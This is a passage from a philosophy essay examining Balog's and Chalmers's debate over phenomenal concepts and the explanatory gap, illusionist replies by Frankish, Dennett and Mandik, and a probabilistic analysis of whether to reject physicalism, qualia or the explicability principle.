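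The account would also answer the weaker version of the principle, on which a missing explanation is only evidence against physicalism. If physicalists and dualists should both expect a gap, finding one favours neither view.

All this depends on whether the world just described is conceivable. Balog points out that identifying every feeling with some physical or functional state involves no conceptual contradiction. Perhaps the concept of experience requires that its subject have some minimal cognitive organisation, which would exclude rocks and stars, but a brain could easily meet that condition. A dualist will reply that the world is still inconceivable, because zombies are conceivable and whatever is conceivable is possible, but this reply defends the disputed principle by assuming it. Chalmers argues against the strategy without starting from this principle.

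### Chalmers's dilemma

Let C be the claim that people have phenomenal concepts with whatever special feature the physicalist proposes, such as containing the experiences they refer to. According to Chalmers, the strategy requires that C be true, that C explain our epistemic situation, and that physical truths explain C. He argues that no version of C can both explain our situation and have a physical explanation:

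- If P and not C is conceivable, then C is not physically explicable.
- If P and not C is not conceivable, then C cannot explain our epistemic situation.

The reasoning behind the first conditional is the same as for experience itself. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the special feature, P does not make it intelligible why we have it. Chalmers relies here only on a connection between conceivability and transparent explanation, and assumes nothing about whether such duplicates are possible.

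Chalmers uses zombies to argue for the second conditional. If physical duplicates without the special feature are inconceivable, then the zombies people conceive of must have it. But these zombies do not share our epistemic situation, which for Chalmers includes whether our beliefs are true and justified and whether they amount to substantive knowledge. When Mary leaves her room, she learns what it is like to see red. Zombie Mary may learn to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps to think "I am in this state now", but she has no experience to learn about. Since both have the special feature, it cannot explain what Mary has learnt.

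Chalmers applies this to the constitutional account by imagining an engineer who builds a system that can embed one of its own neural states, N, in a more complex representation of the form "that state: N". The system might then be able to refer to N. But if the engineer replaced N with another state that did the same job, there would be no reason to expect the system to notice, so the design gives it no knowledge of what N is like in itself. If the engineer stipulates that N is an *experience*, it is reasonable to expect such knowledge, but the stipulation already assumes consciousness. Chalmers calls a purely physical account thin and one that builds in experience thick.

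### Balog's reply

Balog answers that C is ambiguous, because people can state the same fact about concepts in phenomenal or in physical words. "Tom's concept contains the feeling of giddiness" is a phenomenal wording. "Tom's concept contains an instance of B" is a physical one. If C-phen and C-phys stand for the two wordings of C, Chalmers's two conditionals become four:

| Conditional | Is the "if" part true? | Balog's response |
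|---|---|---|
| If P and not C-phen is conceivable, C-phen is not physically explicable | Yes | Accepts that C-phen is not physically explicable |
| If P and not C-phys is conceivable, C-phys is not physically explicable | No | Nothing follows |
| If P and not C-phen is not conceivable, C-phen cannot explain our epistemic situation | No | Nothing follows |
| If P and not C-phys is not conceivable, C-phys cannot explain our epistemic situation | Yes | Accepts that C-phys cannot explain our epistemic situation |

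Anyone who can conceive of zombies can also conceive of physical duplicates who have no phenomenal concepts, at least when thinking of these concepts in phenomenal terms, so "P and not C-phen" is conceivable. But if C-phys is true and written in the language of fundamental physics, P implies it, so "P and not C-phys" is a contradiction. Balog grants that the same holds if C-phys is worded in terms of neurons.

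She then accepts both conclusions that look damaging. C-phys cannot explain our epistemic situation because we are puzzled about how states we think of phenomenally fit into a world we describe physically. Explaining this puzzlement requires mentioning what it is like to have the experience that the concept contains, and nobody can do that in the language of neuroscience. C-phen cannot be physically explained for the same reason that "Tom feels giddy" cannot.

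Balog thinks physicalism survives because C-phen and C-phys express the same fact, one in phenomenal terms and the other in physical terms. P perspicuously explains C-phys, and C-phen perspicuously explains our puzzlement. No perspicuous explanation runs all the way from P to the puzzlement, because it would have to switch from physical to phenomenal terms partway through. But physicalism requires only that the facts be physical, whatever terms people use for them.

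Chalmers suggests that the physicalist might do better with a neutral description that mentions neither experiences nor neurons, such as "some concepts contain the states they refer to." Balog rejects this because such a description leaves out what makes Mary's new knowledge substantial, so it would not explain our situation any better than C-phys does.

The reply is consistent, but it gives the physicalist less than one might have hoped. Chalmers also uses the phrase "the next best thing", and he means a *physical* explanation of the gap. Balog's explanation uses phenomenal terms and is compatible with physicalism. She acknowledges that a dualist who accepts the constitutional account can give the same explanation word for word.

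### Circularity and stalemate

Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply and considers it the most reasonable one open to a physicalist, but he objects that it achieves nothing because it creates a second gap, between P and C-phen. If physicalists explain this gap by features of our concepts of phenomenal concepts, they start a regress, and if they explain it by C itself, they argue in a circle. They could instead say that explanatory gaps are compatible with physicalism, but they need a reason, and they could have applied that reason to pain directly, without a theory of phenomenal concepts.

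Balog denies that the circle is vicious. The physicalist assumes that the principle linking gaps to non-physical facts is false and then explains why it seems true. She adds that Chalmers similarly relies on the disputed principle when he treats the second gap as a reason to doubt that phenomenal concepts are physical. Each side can defend itself if allowed one assumption that the other rejects. "This is a stalemate," she concludes, and which view people reach depends on the assumptions they start with.

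A stalemate is enough for Balog's immediate purpose, because the gap arguments fail to refute physicalism if a physicalist can reasonably reject one of their premises. But a reason to become a physicalist has to come from elsewhere, such as the causal closure of physics. Chalmers could accept much of this, since he says that he is not trying to show in his paper that physicalism is false, only that the strategy neither supports physicalism nor gives grounds for rejecting the arguments against it.

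He is partly right that the theory of concepts is redundant. Balog's reply relies mainly on the claim that a fact can have a perspicuous explanation in one wording and not in another, and she could have made that claim about pain directly. But the theory is still useful because it adds a reason to expect this with pain and not with water. Without that reason, the exception would look arbitrary.

Chalmers allows that a physical account might explain why beliefs about the brain and introspective beliefs do not lead to one another, and that this separation would exist in zombies too. But he objects that the gap arguments start from what people *know* about their experiences, not just from what they believe. He says that explaining only the beliefs better suits physicalists who deny that there is a real gap.

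### One world in two conceptual schemes

In 2012 Balog thought that if anything could break the stalemate, it would be a comparison of physicalism and dualism as whole metaphysical systems, for simplicity and explanatory power. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog doubts that anyone could make this comparison and suggests that both are true.

The dualists she has in mind accept causal closure and hold that actions have a mental cause as well as a sufficient physical one. They expect the same behaviour and the same correlations between feelings and brain states as physicalists do, so no experiment could decide between the two views.

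The physicalist and the dualist still seem to contradict each other, since the physicalist says that B could not occur without giddiness and the dualist says that it could under different laws. Balog proposes that they have different concepts of property and necessity. For the physicalist, a property is something with a place in the causal order, and people may grasp the same property through two unconnected concepts. For the dualist, a special concept of a property gives insight into its nature, so two such concepts that are unconnected must be concepts of different properties. On this proposal, zombies are impossible in the physicalist's sense and possible in the dualist's, and both philosophers describe the same world correctly.

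The dispute between physicalists and dualists differs from an ordinary dispute about words, which people can settle by agreeing on a more basic description. Suppose it was 10 degrees Celsius yesterday and is 20 today. Someone who thinks in Celsius might say that today is twice as hot, and someone who thinks in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 50 and 68, would deny it. They can settle the matter by agreeing on the temperatures. Balog thinks physicalists and dualists have no more basic description to agree on, because they disagree about which concepts to use at the most basic level. Nor can anyone turn one theory into the other just by swapping a few words.

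She accepts that philosophers who believe the world has a single correct division into properties will reject the proposal. The proposal would explain why the dispute is so hard to settle, but so would the simpler hypothesis that one side is right and nobody can prove it. If she is right, the claim that the fundamental truths are all physical is true in one scheme and false in the other. The explicability principle would presumably be part of the dualist's scheme rather than a discovery about the world.

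Balog takes illusionism to be false and sets it aside in that paper, so she does not offer illusionists a scheme of their own. Elsewhere she says that physicalist realism and dualism accommodate common sense and the scientific evidence equally well, and that illusionism does not. An illusionist would dispute which common-sense beliefs count as evidence.

### Whether introspection reveals the nature of a feeling

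Balog thinks we are acquainted with our feelings, meaning that we know them directly and not through something else. She attributes this to the fact that a direct thought about a feeling shares the feeling's character. But she denies that acquaintance gives us any insight into whether the feeling is physical, since introspection involves only having the feeling, not analysing it into its components.

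Goff does not think this is enough. He believes that we have what he calls real acquaintance with our feelings, which means, among other things, that by attending to a feeling we can come to know its real nature, or what it is for someone to have it. His argument is short:

1. We are really acquainted with our phenomenal properties.
2. If we are, and if they have a physical or functional nature, introspection would give us access to that nature.
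3. Introspection gives us no such access.
4. Therefore, phenomenal properties do not have a physical or functional nature.

Goff defends the first premise partly on the grounds that people know a priori that the experience of red is more like the experience of orange than like the experience of green. Real acquaintance would explain this, because someone who grasps the nature of each experience can see how they compare. Goff argues that the constitutional account cannot explain it, because if a concept refers to an experience only by containing it, the thinker need not know anything about the experience's nature. Similarly, people may associate the name "John" with being a cad, but if the name refers to John because of its causal history, they do not know a priori that he is one.

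Balog can say that Tom's concept is not blind in this way, since he grasps giddiness in terms of what it is like. She would then need to explain how he can know from this grasp how feelings resemble one another but not what they are made of. She reports that the philosopher Ned Block suggested in conversation that acquaintance does not reveal the essence of a phenomenal property under all its conceptualisations. On this view, introspection and neuroscience could both reveal the nature of pain in ways that nobody could connect by reasoning.

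Goff finds this hard to make sense of. He asks what would stop him from believing in a loving guardian angel and identifying her with his bedspread, if two descriptions can each reveal the whole nature of a thing without any intelligible connection between them. The comparison is not quite fair, because feelings vary in detail with brain states, while nothing about a bedspread varies with an angel's love. But he is right that the evidence for identifying feelings with brain states would then have to come entirely from correlations and general theoretical considerations.

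A physicalist who gives up the explicability principle still has to answer Goff, whose argument needs only the narrower principle that there are no brute connections between descriptions that reveal the real natures of things. Goff says that he does not accept that all facts can be derived a priori from the fundamental ones, and that he would have no objection to this sort of physicalism if phenomenal concepts were merely blind pointers.

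### Illusionist objections

Frankish first replies to Balog that a concept can contain a state without referring to it. The concept of an atom shows this, and so does the comparison with quotation marks, which refer to the word inside them only by convention. Balog grants that a physicalist still has to explain how what a concept contains helps determine what it refers to. This omission is real but hardly fatal, since philosophers disagree about how physical things refer to anything at all.

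A more serious objection is that such concepts might not puzzle anyone. Frankish asks us to imagine a concept of the same kind for a state with no felt quality, such as a belief. The concept might represent the belief directly and be unconnected to anything neuroscientists say about it. Yet people might easily accept that the belief is a brain state, whereas they cannot understand how pain *could* be physical. He concludes that the account at best explains why people think feelings could be non-physical, and doesn't explain how they could be physical.

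Balog's yogis, who have a direct concept of a brain state called a "flurg", are a good test of this objection, although she invented them for another purpose. Balog later says that the flurg is present in the yogi's thought just as a feeling is present in a phenomenal concept, as far as one can describe presence without mentioning experience. But a flurg doesn't feel like anything, and the yogis aren't tempted to think it has a special nature. Similarly, Chalmers thinks a yogi who enters a new brain state learns only something trivial, roughly that *that* sort of state is that sort of state.

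The yogis therefore seem to support Frankish, because their concepts are direct and contain what they refer to, yet produce no puzzlement. Balog accepts that the features phenomenal concepts share with yogi concepts cannot explain why experience puzzles us. She says the difference is acquaintance, which we can understand only in phenomenal terms. She thinks this difference also explains why introspecting thoughts is less puzzling than introspecting feelings.

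This answer is consistent with physicalism, because the difference between a flurg and a feeling may be physical even if we can describe it only in phenomenal terms. But it makes it harder to claim, as Balog sometimes does, that phenomenal concepts, rather than the nature of phenomenality, explain the gaps, because the concept has the same structure in both cases and there is a puzzle only when the state inside it is an experience.

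Frankish also objects that, on Balog's view, experiences have their phenomenal character before anybody applies a concept to them. If people already have some grasp of that character, he argues, features of their concepts cannot explain away what is puzzling about it. A physicalist can reply that having an experience is not the same as grasping its nature. Goff, who is not a physicalist, gives the example of a bird that has experiences but can't attend to them or form beliefs about them. The bird is not puzzled about how its brain produces them, because asking that question requires concepts. This reply explains where the puzzlement comes from, but it does not give a perspicuous explanation of the experience's character.

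Tartaglia thinks the strategy gets phenomenal concepts wrong. People learn what phenomenal red is supposed to be by contrasting it with the redness of a flower. Anyone can see the flower's colour, but phenomenal red exists only from the point of view of the person experiencing it. He compares a physicalist who identifies phenomenal red with a brain state to someone who says the concepts of a square and a circle are two conceptions of the same thing. If a phenomenal concept does refer to a brain state, he argues, it misconceives that state beyond all recognition, and the experience as people conceive of it is an illusion.

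Tartaglia mainly attacks the claim that phenomenal concepts are "empty" and merely point to their objects. Balog instead thinks they give us a substantial grasp of experience, but she does hold that they leave open whether experience is physical, which Tartaglia also denies. But a concept can fail to present something as physical without presenting it as non-physical. Tom may think his giddiness is unlike anything in a brain, but this could be a conclusion he has drawn about the feeling rather than part of his concept of it.

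"Subjective" here might mean that only Tom can think about his giddiness by having it. A physicalist can easily accept this, because nobody else's thoughts contain Tom's brain states. But it might instead mean that giddiness has a nature that no objective description could capture under any concept. If Tom's concept of the feeling includes this, then no brain state fits the concept.

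## How illusionists use the gaps

If no brain state fits Tom's concept of giddiness, a dualist will say that something non-physical does, while Frankish will say that nothing does. Both start from the explanatory gap, the conceivability of zombies and the fact that people know phenomenal properties only from the inside. Frankish thinks this evidence supports illusionism at least as well as it supports radical realism.

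### The argument from anomalousness

Frankish takes his epigraph from the magician James Randi, who said that if the self-proclaimed psychic Uri Geller was using divine powers, he was doing it "the hard way". When something seems inexplicable and a trick could produce the same appearance, the trick is usually the better explanation. Applied to phenomenal properties, the argument goes roughly as follows:

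1. Phenomenal properties seem anomalous. They resist physical explanation, and people can detect them only from a certain perspective.
2. When something seems anomalous in this way, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion, provided that we could be mistaken about it.
3. We could be mistaken about phenomenal properties.
4. Therefore, phenomenal properties are probably an illusion.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so the premises could all be true and the conclusion false.

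The third premise needs the most defence, because many realists think that nobody can be wrong about whether she is in pain. Frankish imagines a "representational zombie", a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It could not form beliefs about its pain, remember it, report it or act on it. So a phenomenal property can make a difference to someone's mental life only if her mind represents it, and representations can be false. She cannot check them by introspecting again, since that would only give her more representations. In an interview with Katarína Sklutová, *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), Frankish adds that our conviction that we are acquainted with mental qualities would come entirely from the introspective system. We could not tell whether the qualities were there or whether our brains just made us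 react as if they were.

Frankish also says that introspection looks inaccurate where we can check it, because phenomenal properties do not show up when we examine the brain from outside. This is weaker evidence, because someone who identifies pain with C-fibre firing will say that pain does show up when we observe the fibres firing. A scientist who looks at the fibres cannot recognise their firing as pain, but this is the explanatory gap again.

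Realists can deny the third premise by claiming that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, with no representation in between. Frankish answers that we would lose any certainty this gave us as soon as we thought or talked about the experience, because both require representations. In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, Goff replies that acquaintance may be a kind of representation, and that realists do not need certainty. Seeing a table does not guarantee that the table exists, but it is a good reason to think so. Frankish is happy with this answer, since a realist who gives it has agreed that the evidence of introspection is open to question.

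### The zombie argument in reverse

Balog reconstructs the illusionist's reasoning as a deductive argument. She keeps the first three premises of the simple zombie argument and replaces the fourth, that Q is true, with physicalism:

1. P and not Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If Q is true and P and not Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Physicalism is true.
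5. Therefore, Q is false.

Because Q can be any positive truth about phenomenal properties, it follows that there are no such truths. The argument is valid. Its first three premises together imply that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. Tartaglia agrees with this but rejects physicalism, so he has to support illusionism in some other way.

Frankish's own argument is more modest. It presumes only that scientists should avoid radical changes to their theories if modest ones will do, and it does not have physicalism as a premise. Closer To Truth reports that his concerns are mainly explanatory and do not come from a dogmatic commitment to physicalism. The fourth premise of the reversed argument also has to rule out Russellian monism, so it is a stronger assumption than it may look.

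Balog finds it odd that illusionists doubt consciousness but never doubt the principle that links gaps in our understanding to gaps in the world. This is a fair complaint against anyone persuaded by the reversed argument, but not against illusionism itself, which does not imply the second premise. If illusionism is true, P is true and Q is false in the actual world, so "P and not Q" is possible simply because it is true. Someone could be an illusionist for other reasons and think that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility.

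### Whether Frankish accepts the explicability principle

Balog says Frankish borrows two premises from the gap arguments: that there are no physical explanations of qualia, and the explicability principle. Frankish clearly accepts the first, but he never states the second, which Balog infers from what he says about anomalousness.

Some of what Frankish says suggests that he accepts the explicability principle. He argues that if phenomenal concepts refer to feels, conservative realists must either explain how these feels can be physical or accept that the concepts misrepresent experience. Those are the only options if there can't be a physical feel that nobody can explain. But he later admits that his objections assume we are looking for an explanation of consciousness. Physicalists can resist them if they are content to live with an explanatory gap, as Levine is, though others "may prefer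 an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". Someone who believed the explicability principle would instead say that the contented physicalists are wrong, because if pain is real and not fundamental, it must have a perspicuous explanation.

Frankish comes closest to the principle in his reply to Jesse Prinz. In *Against Illusionism* (2016), Prinz defends reductive realism, which identifies phenomenal qualities with physical or functional states. According to Frankish, Prinz thinks that illusionists and dualists both expect too much of a physicalist theory. On this view, scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them from physics, and we are justified in accepting a theory if it explains enough of the features of consciousness.

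Prinz also says that a gap would remain because we know our experiences by having them, not by representing them, and science cannot give us knowledge of this kind. He thinks this knowledge is not mysterious. The brain states that make up an experience are available to higher cognition, and they carry information about themselves as well as about the world because they present the world in a subjective way. For example, they present colours in categories whose boundaries come from our minds.

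Frankish grants that we may first infer identities from partial explanations, but says that "we expect to be able to render them intelligible". He asks why consciousness should be an exception, particularly when the unexplained feature is so central. He calls an approach that does not explain phenomenality itself "too partial". He also doubts Prinz's account of acquaintance. Access to a brain state that represents a tomato tells us about the tomato, and he does not see how it could tell us about the intrinsic nature of the brain state. If the state divides colours where the world does not, that arguably shows only that it misrepresents the world.

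This exchange partly supports Balog. Frankish wants more than a well-supported identity, and he counts the lack of an intelligible one against realism. But he is talking about how higher-level properties relate to more basic ones, and expecting an explanation there does not commit him to the view that every truth must have one. His question about exceptions also leaves room for an answer. Prinz and Balog both offer one, and Frankish argues against their answers in detail, which he would not need to do if he thought exceptions were impossible.

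Frankish probably accepts the rule that inquirers should look for perspicuous explanations everywhere, but that rule does not imply that whatever we fail to explain is unreal.

### What the argument needs instead

Frankish can rely on a weaker principle, that the lack of a clear explanation for a supposed truth is evidence that it and physicalism are not both true. Balog's conceivable exceptions to the explicability principle do not count against this weaker one. Frankish then needs his presumption in favour of conservative theories to decide which of the two to reject.

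Balog's account of phenomenal concepts is more of a threat. Frankish claims that if there is "even a remote possibility" that we are mistaken about phenomenal consciousness, there is a strong inference that we are. Whether this is right depends on how surprising the gap would be if phenomenal properties were real. Suppose someone gives illusionism one chance in a hundred before considering the gap. For the gap to make illusionism more likely than not, it would have to be more than ninety-nine times as likely if phenomenal properties are illusory as if they are real. Balog thinks people would find a gap even if pain were a brain state, because of how they think about their own pains. If she is right, the gap is about equally likely either way, so it is hardly evidence for illusionism.

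Frankish can reply that the special features of phenomenal concepts would not be enough to puzzle anyone. The example of the yogis and their flurgs gives this some support. But the argument then depends on whether Balog's theory of concepts explains the puzzlement, and showing that Frankish holds the explicability principle would not settle that.

Frankish has since moved to an argument that does not need even a weak principle about explanation. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish 2024), he says that he used to focus on the claim that phenomenal properties are anomalous, but now considers irreducible subjectivity "the heart of the matter". If a phenomenal property is by definition one that no third-person description can capture, then anyone who thinks that P captures everything has to deny that phenomenal properties exist.

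The illusionist argument from the gaps does not apply to the properties Balog believes in, because on her view a third-person account need not leave out any fact about them. Frankish asks physicalists with views like hers how their realism differs from illusionism. This is the old problem of diet qualia, which is more about what "phenomenal" means than about gaps.

### Conflicting with science and adding to it

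Frankish's comparison with psychokinesis suggests that phenomenal properties are at odds with science. Goff distinguishes two ways in which a claim can be anomalous:

- **By inconsistency:** the claim contradicts what we have good empirical reason to believe. An example is the creationist claim that the world is between 6,000 and 10,000 years old.
- **By irreducibility:** the claim requires us to believe in more than the empirical evidence does. An example is the claim that there is a God who never intervenes in the world, assuming that arguments from design fail.

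Goff thinks that realism about consciousness is not anomalous by inconsistency, because a Russellian monist can accept the whole scientific account of what matter does. It may well be anomalous by irreducibility, but he sees nothing wrong with that. We should not believe in things for no reason, but introspection seems to give us a reason to believe in pain, and evidence that introspection is sometimes wrong does not show that it counts for nothing. Goff also thinks that the past success of science is no evidence that colours, tastes and smells do not exist, because that science ignored them. Galileo made a mathematical description of matter possible by taking these qualities out of matter and putting them in the soul.

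Frankish agrees that radical realism need not be strictly inconsistent with science if it takes the form of Russellian monism, though he thinks interactionist dualism is a different matter. He also agrees that Goff's proposed addition to the scientific picture is not incoherent. But he argues that illusionism is more economical and explains more. Because Russellian monists treat phenomenal properties as intrinsic, their theory makes no predictions about how physical systems behave. Researchers also cannot compare one another's introspective episodes, and a single researcher cannot check that she remembers her own correctly. Frankish calls the theory a "fifth wheel" and would fall back on it only if every attempt to explain consciousness within the standard framework had failed.

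The concession weakens the comparison with psychokinesis. If people could move objects by thought, without any known force, physics would be wrong or incomplete about how objects move, so the evidence for physics is also evidence that psychokinesis is a trick. That evidence does not count against intrinsic properties that leave every physical prediction unchanged. Frankish can still argue that a theory without these properties is simpler, but simplicity is a reason to leave them out only if we have no good independent reason to believe in them. He thinks introspection is a poor source of such reasons because it gives each of us a "parochial" view of one small part of the world, while Goff thinks it is as good as perception.

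### Whether an illusionist can accept the gaps

Frankish told Sklutová that consciousness does not really present a hard problem, and that it is special because it *seems* to. An illusionist can therefore accept the gaps only in a qualified sense. If there are no phenomenal truths, physics cannot leave any unexplained, and Mary cannot be ignorant of any. But an illusionist can say that the concept of a phenomenal property has no a priori connection with physical concepts, and that nothing in P would explain such a property if there were one.

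A zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal properties. Illusionism holds that nobody has phenomenal properties, so Frankish accepts that we are zombies in this technical sense. This looks awkward because philosophers usually describe zombies as dark inside, as if all their experience were like blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. Frankish thinks this is a poor description of us, and of zombies too, because they have the same introspective mechanisms as we do. People who picture a zombie as dark inside are imagining a creature with different mechanisms.

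He explains this by distinguishing two senses in which experiences can be "like something":

| | Phenomenal sense | Functional sense |
|---|---|---|
| What it means | The creature's experiences have phenomenal properties | The creature represents its own experiences to itself |
| Is there something it is like to be a person? | No, according to illusionists | Yes |
| Is there something it is like to be a zombie? | No | Yes |
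| Does it seem to follow from P? | No | Yes, if representation is a physical or functional matter |

Frankish asks us to suppose that we knew everything about our sensory states, their effects and our introspective access to them. Illusionists claim that we could not then clearly imagine a creature that had the same states, with the same effects and introspective access, but lacked an inner life like ours.

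Balog objects that this undermines his main reason for being an illusionist. If he means conceivability and not just what people can picture, he is saying that facts about function and representation are conceptually sufficient for an inner life, so there would be no conceptual gap. That would remove the case for radical realism, but also the case against conservative realism, because a physicalist could accept the analysis and say that inner lives are both real and physical.

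Frankish replies that Balog has mistaken his suggestion, though he admits that he may not have expressed it clearly. He does not think that our present notion of what experience is like is functional, but he suggests that as we learn more about introspection, we may start to think of our inner lives in the functional sense, as processes that create an illusion. He compares this to working out how a magic trick is done. We then see a series of clever manipulations where we used to see a miracle, but this does not mean that the miracle was real all along.

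This answers the charge of inconsistency as long as we distinguish the two senses. In the phenomenal sense, zombies remain conceivable however much anyone learns. Illusionists can accept this because they think everyone is a zombie, so the first premise of the reversed argument stands. In the functional sense, there was never much of a gap, since many dualists would agree that P settles which creatures represent their own experiences. Goff is an exception because he thinks thought is itself a form of consciousness. If he is right, Frankish cannot use the functional sense as he wants to.

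But Frankish's claim about zombies then sounds less interesting. If "inner life" has its functional sense, the claim is that a creature with all our representations has an inner life made up of representations, which a realist need not deny. Balog complains that using "what it is like" for this is only "a funny way to dress up" talk about function and representation. It changes the meaning of the phrase without adding to what we know about experience.

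In his reply, Frankish also predicts that once we know enough, we will stop feeling that a functional description leaves something out. He thinks we may sometimes slip back into the old way of seeing our experiences and feel the pull of the hard problem again, but that this will seem less and less relevant. Nobody can test this prediction yet. Even if it came true, a conservative realist could say that people had finally learnt what felt qualities are, as they once learnt what heat is. The comparison with magic favours Frankish only if the ordinary concept of a felt quality rules out a physical explanation, as the concept of a miracle does. The concept rules one out if felt qualities are irreducibly subjective by definition, but not on the minimal definition, which leaves their nature open.

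### Doubts about the intuitions and the terms

Daniel Dennett takes the gaps less seriously. According to Closer To Truth's *Dennett's Illusionism*, he denies that there is anything more to consciousness than functions and dispositions. His treatment of Mary and the blue banana shows that he thinks people who see a gap have not imagined the physical facts in enough detail. This view makes it hard for him to use the gap as evidence, because if the gap disappears for anyone who thinks carefully enough, phenomenal properties do not resist explanation. A conservative realist could then say that only the gap is an illusion.

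Dennett attacks phenomenal properties more directly. One of his examples, which Frankish endorses, is change blindness. People can fail to notice that part of an image keeps changing colour if something briefly masks the image between presentations. Dennett asks realists whether their phenomenal properties were changing before they noticed. If the properties were changing, for all realists know this happens constantly. If the properties did not change until realists noticed, judgements seem to create them. If realists say they do not know, it is unclear what could settle the question. Dennett concludes that the notion of a phenomenal property is a mess.

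A realist can accept the first answer. Balog grants that introspection may be unreliable about things like the quality of peripheral vision, but denies that these doubts extend to an experience someone is attending to now. A change nobody was attending to would therefore do little to undermine her view. If Dennett is right, though, illusionists may not need the gaps. Frankish himself suspects that phenomenal concepts involve inconsistent commitments. If they do, Q is false regardless of P, and the reversed zombie argument is unnecessary.

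In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (Mandik 2016), Pete Mandik goes further and doubts that there is a clear claim to affirm or deny. "Phenomenal" is a technical term that philosophers explain only with other technical terms, such as "qualitative", "feely" and "what-it's-like". Radical realists can at least tell people to look inwards and say they mean properties like *that*, but illusionists think there is nothing there to point at. Illusionists could say they mean whatever radical realists are talking about, but radical realists may not all be talking about the same thing. Mandik therefore recommends "qualia quietism", the view that these terms have so little content that neither affirming nor denying the existence of qualia is informative. If he is right, "P and not Q" is not clear enough for us to ask whether it is conceivable, so the zombie argument and its reversal both fail.

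Mandik also doubts that there is an illusion. An illusion has to be systematic. Many people see the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure as unequal when they are the same length, whereas a man who thinks his keys are in his briefcase when they are on his desk has just made a mistake. When Mandik sees something green, his experience does not seem to him to violate the laws of nature. People may feel something is anomalous when they think about a vivid blue and brain processes at the same time, but he thinks this feeling requires much philosophical sophistication.

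Frankish answers that people learn the concept of a phenomenal property through a kind of language game, in which they think about how pain feels, ask where the colour of an afterimage is, and imagine zombies or people who see colours inverted. Many of these moves are familiar outside philosophy, and children invent some of them. He concedes that introspection alone does not lead people to judge that their experiences are anomalous. But he says that once they have learnt the game and reflected a little, they reliably conclude that there is a hard problem. Likewise, he says, people need some grasp of probability before they can fall for the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle that most people get wrong.

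"Reliably" may be too strong. Philosophers know the game better than anyone, yet many of them deny that there is a hard problem. The concession also matters for the argument from anomalousness. If people find their experiences anomalous only after learning to think about them in a certain way, perhaps the felt qualities are real and this way of thinking is at fault, as weak illusionists believe. Frankish replies that the concept has a basis in introspection too, because introspection gives us only a caricature of what is happening in our brains. To show that the felt qualities belong to the caricature, he would have to explain how introspection produces it.

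## Which to give up: the principle, physicalism or qualia

Illusionists cannot yet explain how introspection produces such a caricature, but they could accept that if every alternative were worse. Anyone who accepts the gap between physical and phenomenal truths has to reject at least one of the explicability principle, physicalism, and the claim that qualia are real. The gap alone doesn't determine which. Frankish rejects qualia, and Balog argues that this is the wrong choice whether or not the explicability principle is true.

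### Balog's dilemma

According to PhilPeople's abstract of her commentary, Balog thinks Frankish is wrong to accept the principle, and that even if he were right, it would be more plausible to deny physicalism than to deny qualia. She doesn't call this a dilemma, but it has the form of one:

1. The explicability principle is either true or false.
2. If it is false, the gaps give us no reason to deny that qualia are real.
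3. If it is true, we have to give up physicalism or qualia, and we should give up physicalism, because belief in qualia is better supported.
4. Therefore, the gaps never justify denying that qualia are real.

The second premise is slightly too strong. Even if the principle has exceptions, a missing explanation could still be evidence that physicalism and qualia are incompatible. Balog therefore needs her account of phenomenal concepts, which implies that people would find a gap even if qualia were physical.

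The third premise is about whether physicalism or belief in qualia is better supported. As Balog reads him, Frankish thinks our reasons for physicalism override our reasons to believe in qualia, and she describes her own view as "just the reverse". She compares illusionism with the hypothesis that there is no external world. That hypothesis also fits our data in a sense, but hardly anyone takes it seriously, because so much else depends on the belief it denies. Balog thinks belief in qualia is just as basic. An illusionist therefore has to do much more than show that the view is coherent and fits some plausible principles. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog repeats that if physicalism did exclude consciousness, dualism would be preferable to illusionism.

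### How the verdict depends on starting confidence

To see what the dilemma depends on, suppose that Ruth and Leo each assess the three claims separately, using the evidence for each. Ruth gives physicalism a probability of 0.9, qualia 0.99 and the principle 0.7. Leo gives physicalism 0.95, qualia 0.6 and the principle 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative. Both then accept the gap and realise that the three claims can't all be true.

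If the claims are independent, Ruth started with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.62, that all three were true. She now has to rule that out, which leaves 0.38. Her doubt about the principle was 0.3, so her new probability that it is false is 0.3 divided by 0.38, or about 0.80. In general, if *p*, *q* and *e* are the starting probabilities of physicalism, qualia and the principle, then:

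probability that qualia are not real = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p* × *q* × *e*)

The formulas for the other two claims have the same denominator. The table also shows what happens if Ruth and Leo are certain of the principle.

| Starting point | Principle false | Physicalism false | Qualia not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Leo | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Ruth, certain of the principle | 0 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
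| Leo, certain of the principle | 0 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

(The rows add up to more than 1 because more than one claim may be false.)

Ruth reasons as Balog recommends and gives up the principle, or physicalism if she is certain of the principle. Leo becomes an illusionist whether or not he is certain of the principle. Neither has made a mistake, because the conflict multiplies all of a person's doubts by the same factor, so the claim they doubted most at the start is still the one they doubt most. The choice between physicalism and qualia does not depend on how confident they are in the principle. Someone who uses the gaps to argue for illusionism must therefore already have doubted qualia more than physicalism.

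The three claims are probably not independent. For example, the success of science supports both physicalism and the principle, so someone who loses confidence in one should probably lose some confidence in the other. But dependence doesn't change the order of the claims from most to least likely to be false. If any claim is false, the three are not all true, so the updated probability that a claim is false is the starting probability that it is false, divided by the probability that the three are not all true. Dependence changes only the denominator, which is the same for every claim. With Ruth's starting figures, however the claims depend on each other, the probability that the principle is false is between 0.73 and 1, that physicalism is false between 0.24 and 0.33, and that qualia are not real between 0.02 and 0.03.

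Counting the same evidence twice would be a more serious error. If Leo gives only 0.6 probability to qualia being real because he cannot see how they could be physical, he has already taken the gap into account. He should not lower the figure again when he notices the conflict, unless he has some other reason to doubt that qualia are real.

### "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist"

Some realists think no such reason could exist, because illusionism is incoherent. If they are right, the probability that qualia exist starts at 1, and no conflict with other claims can lower it.

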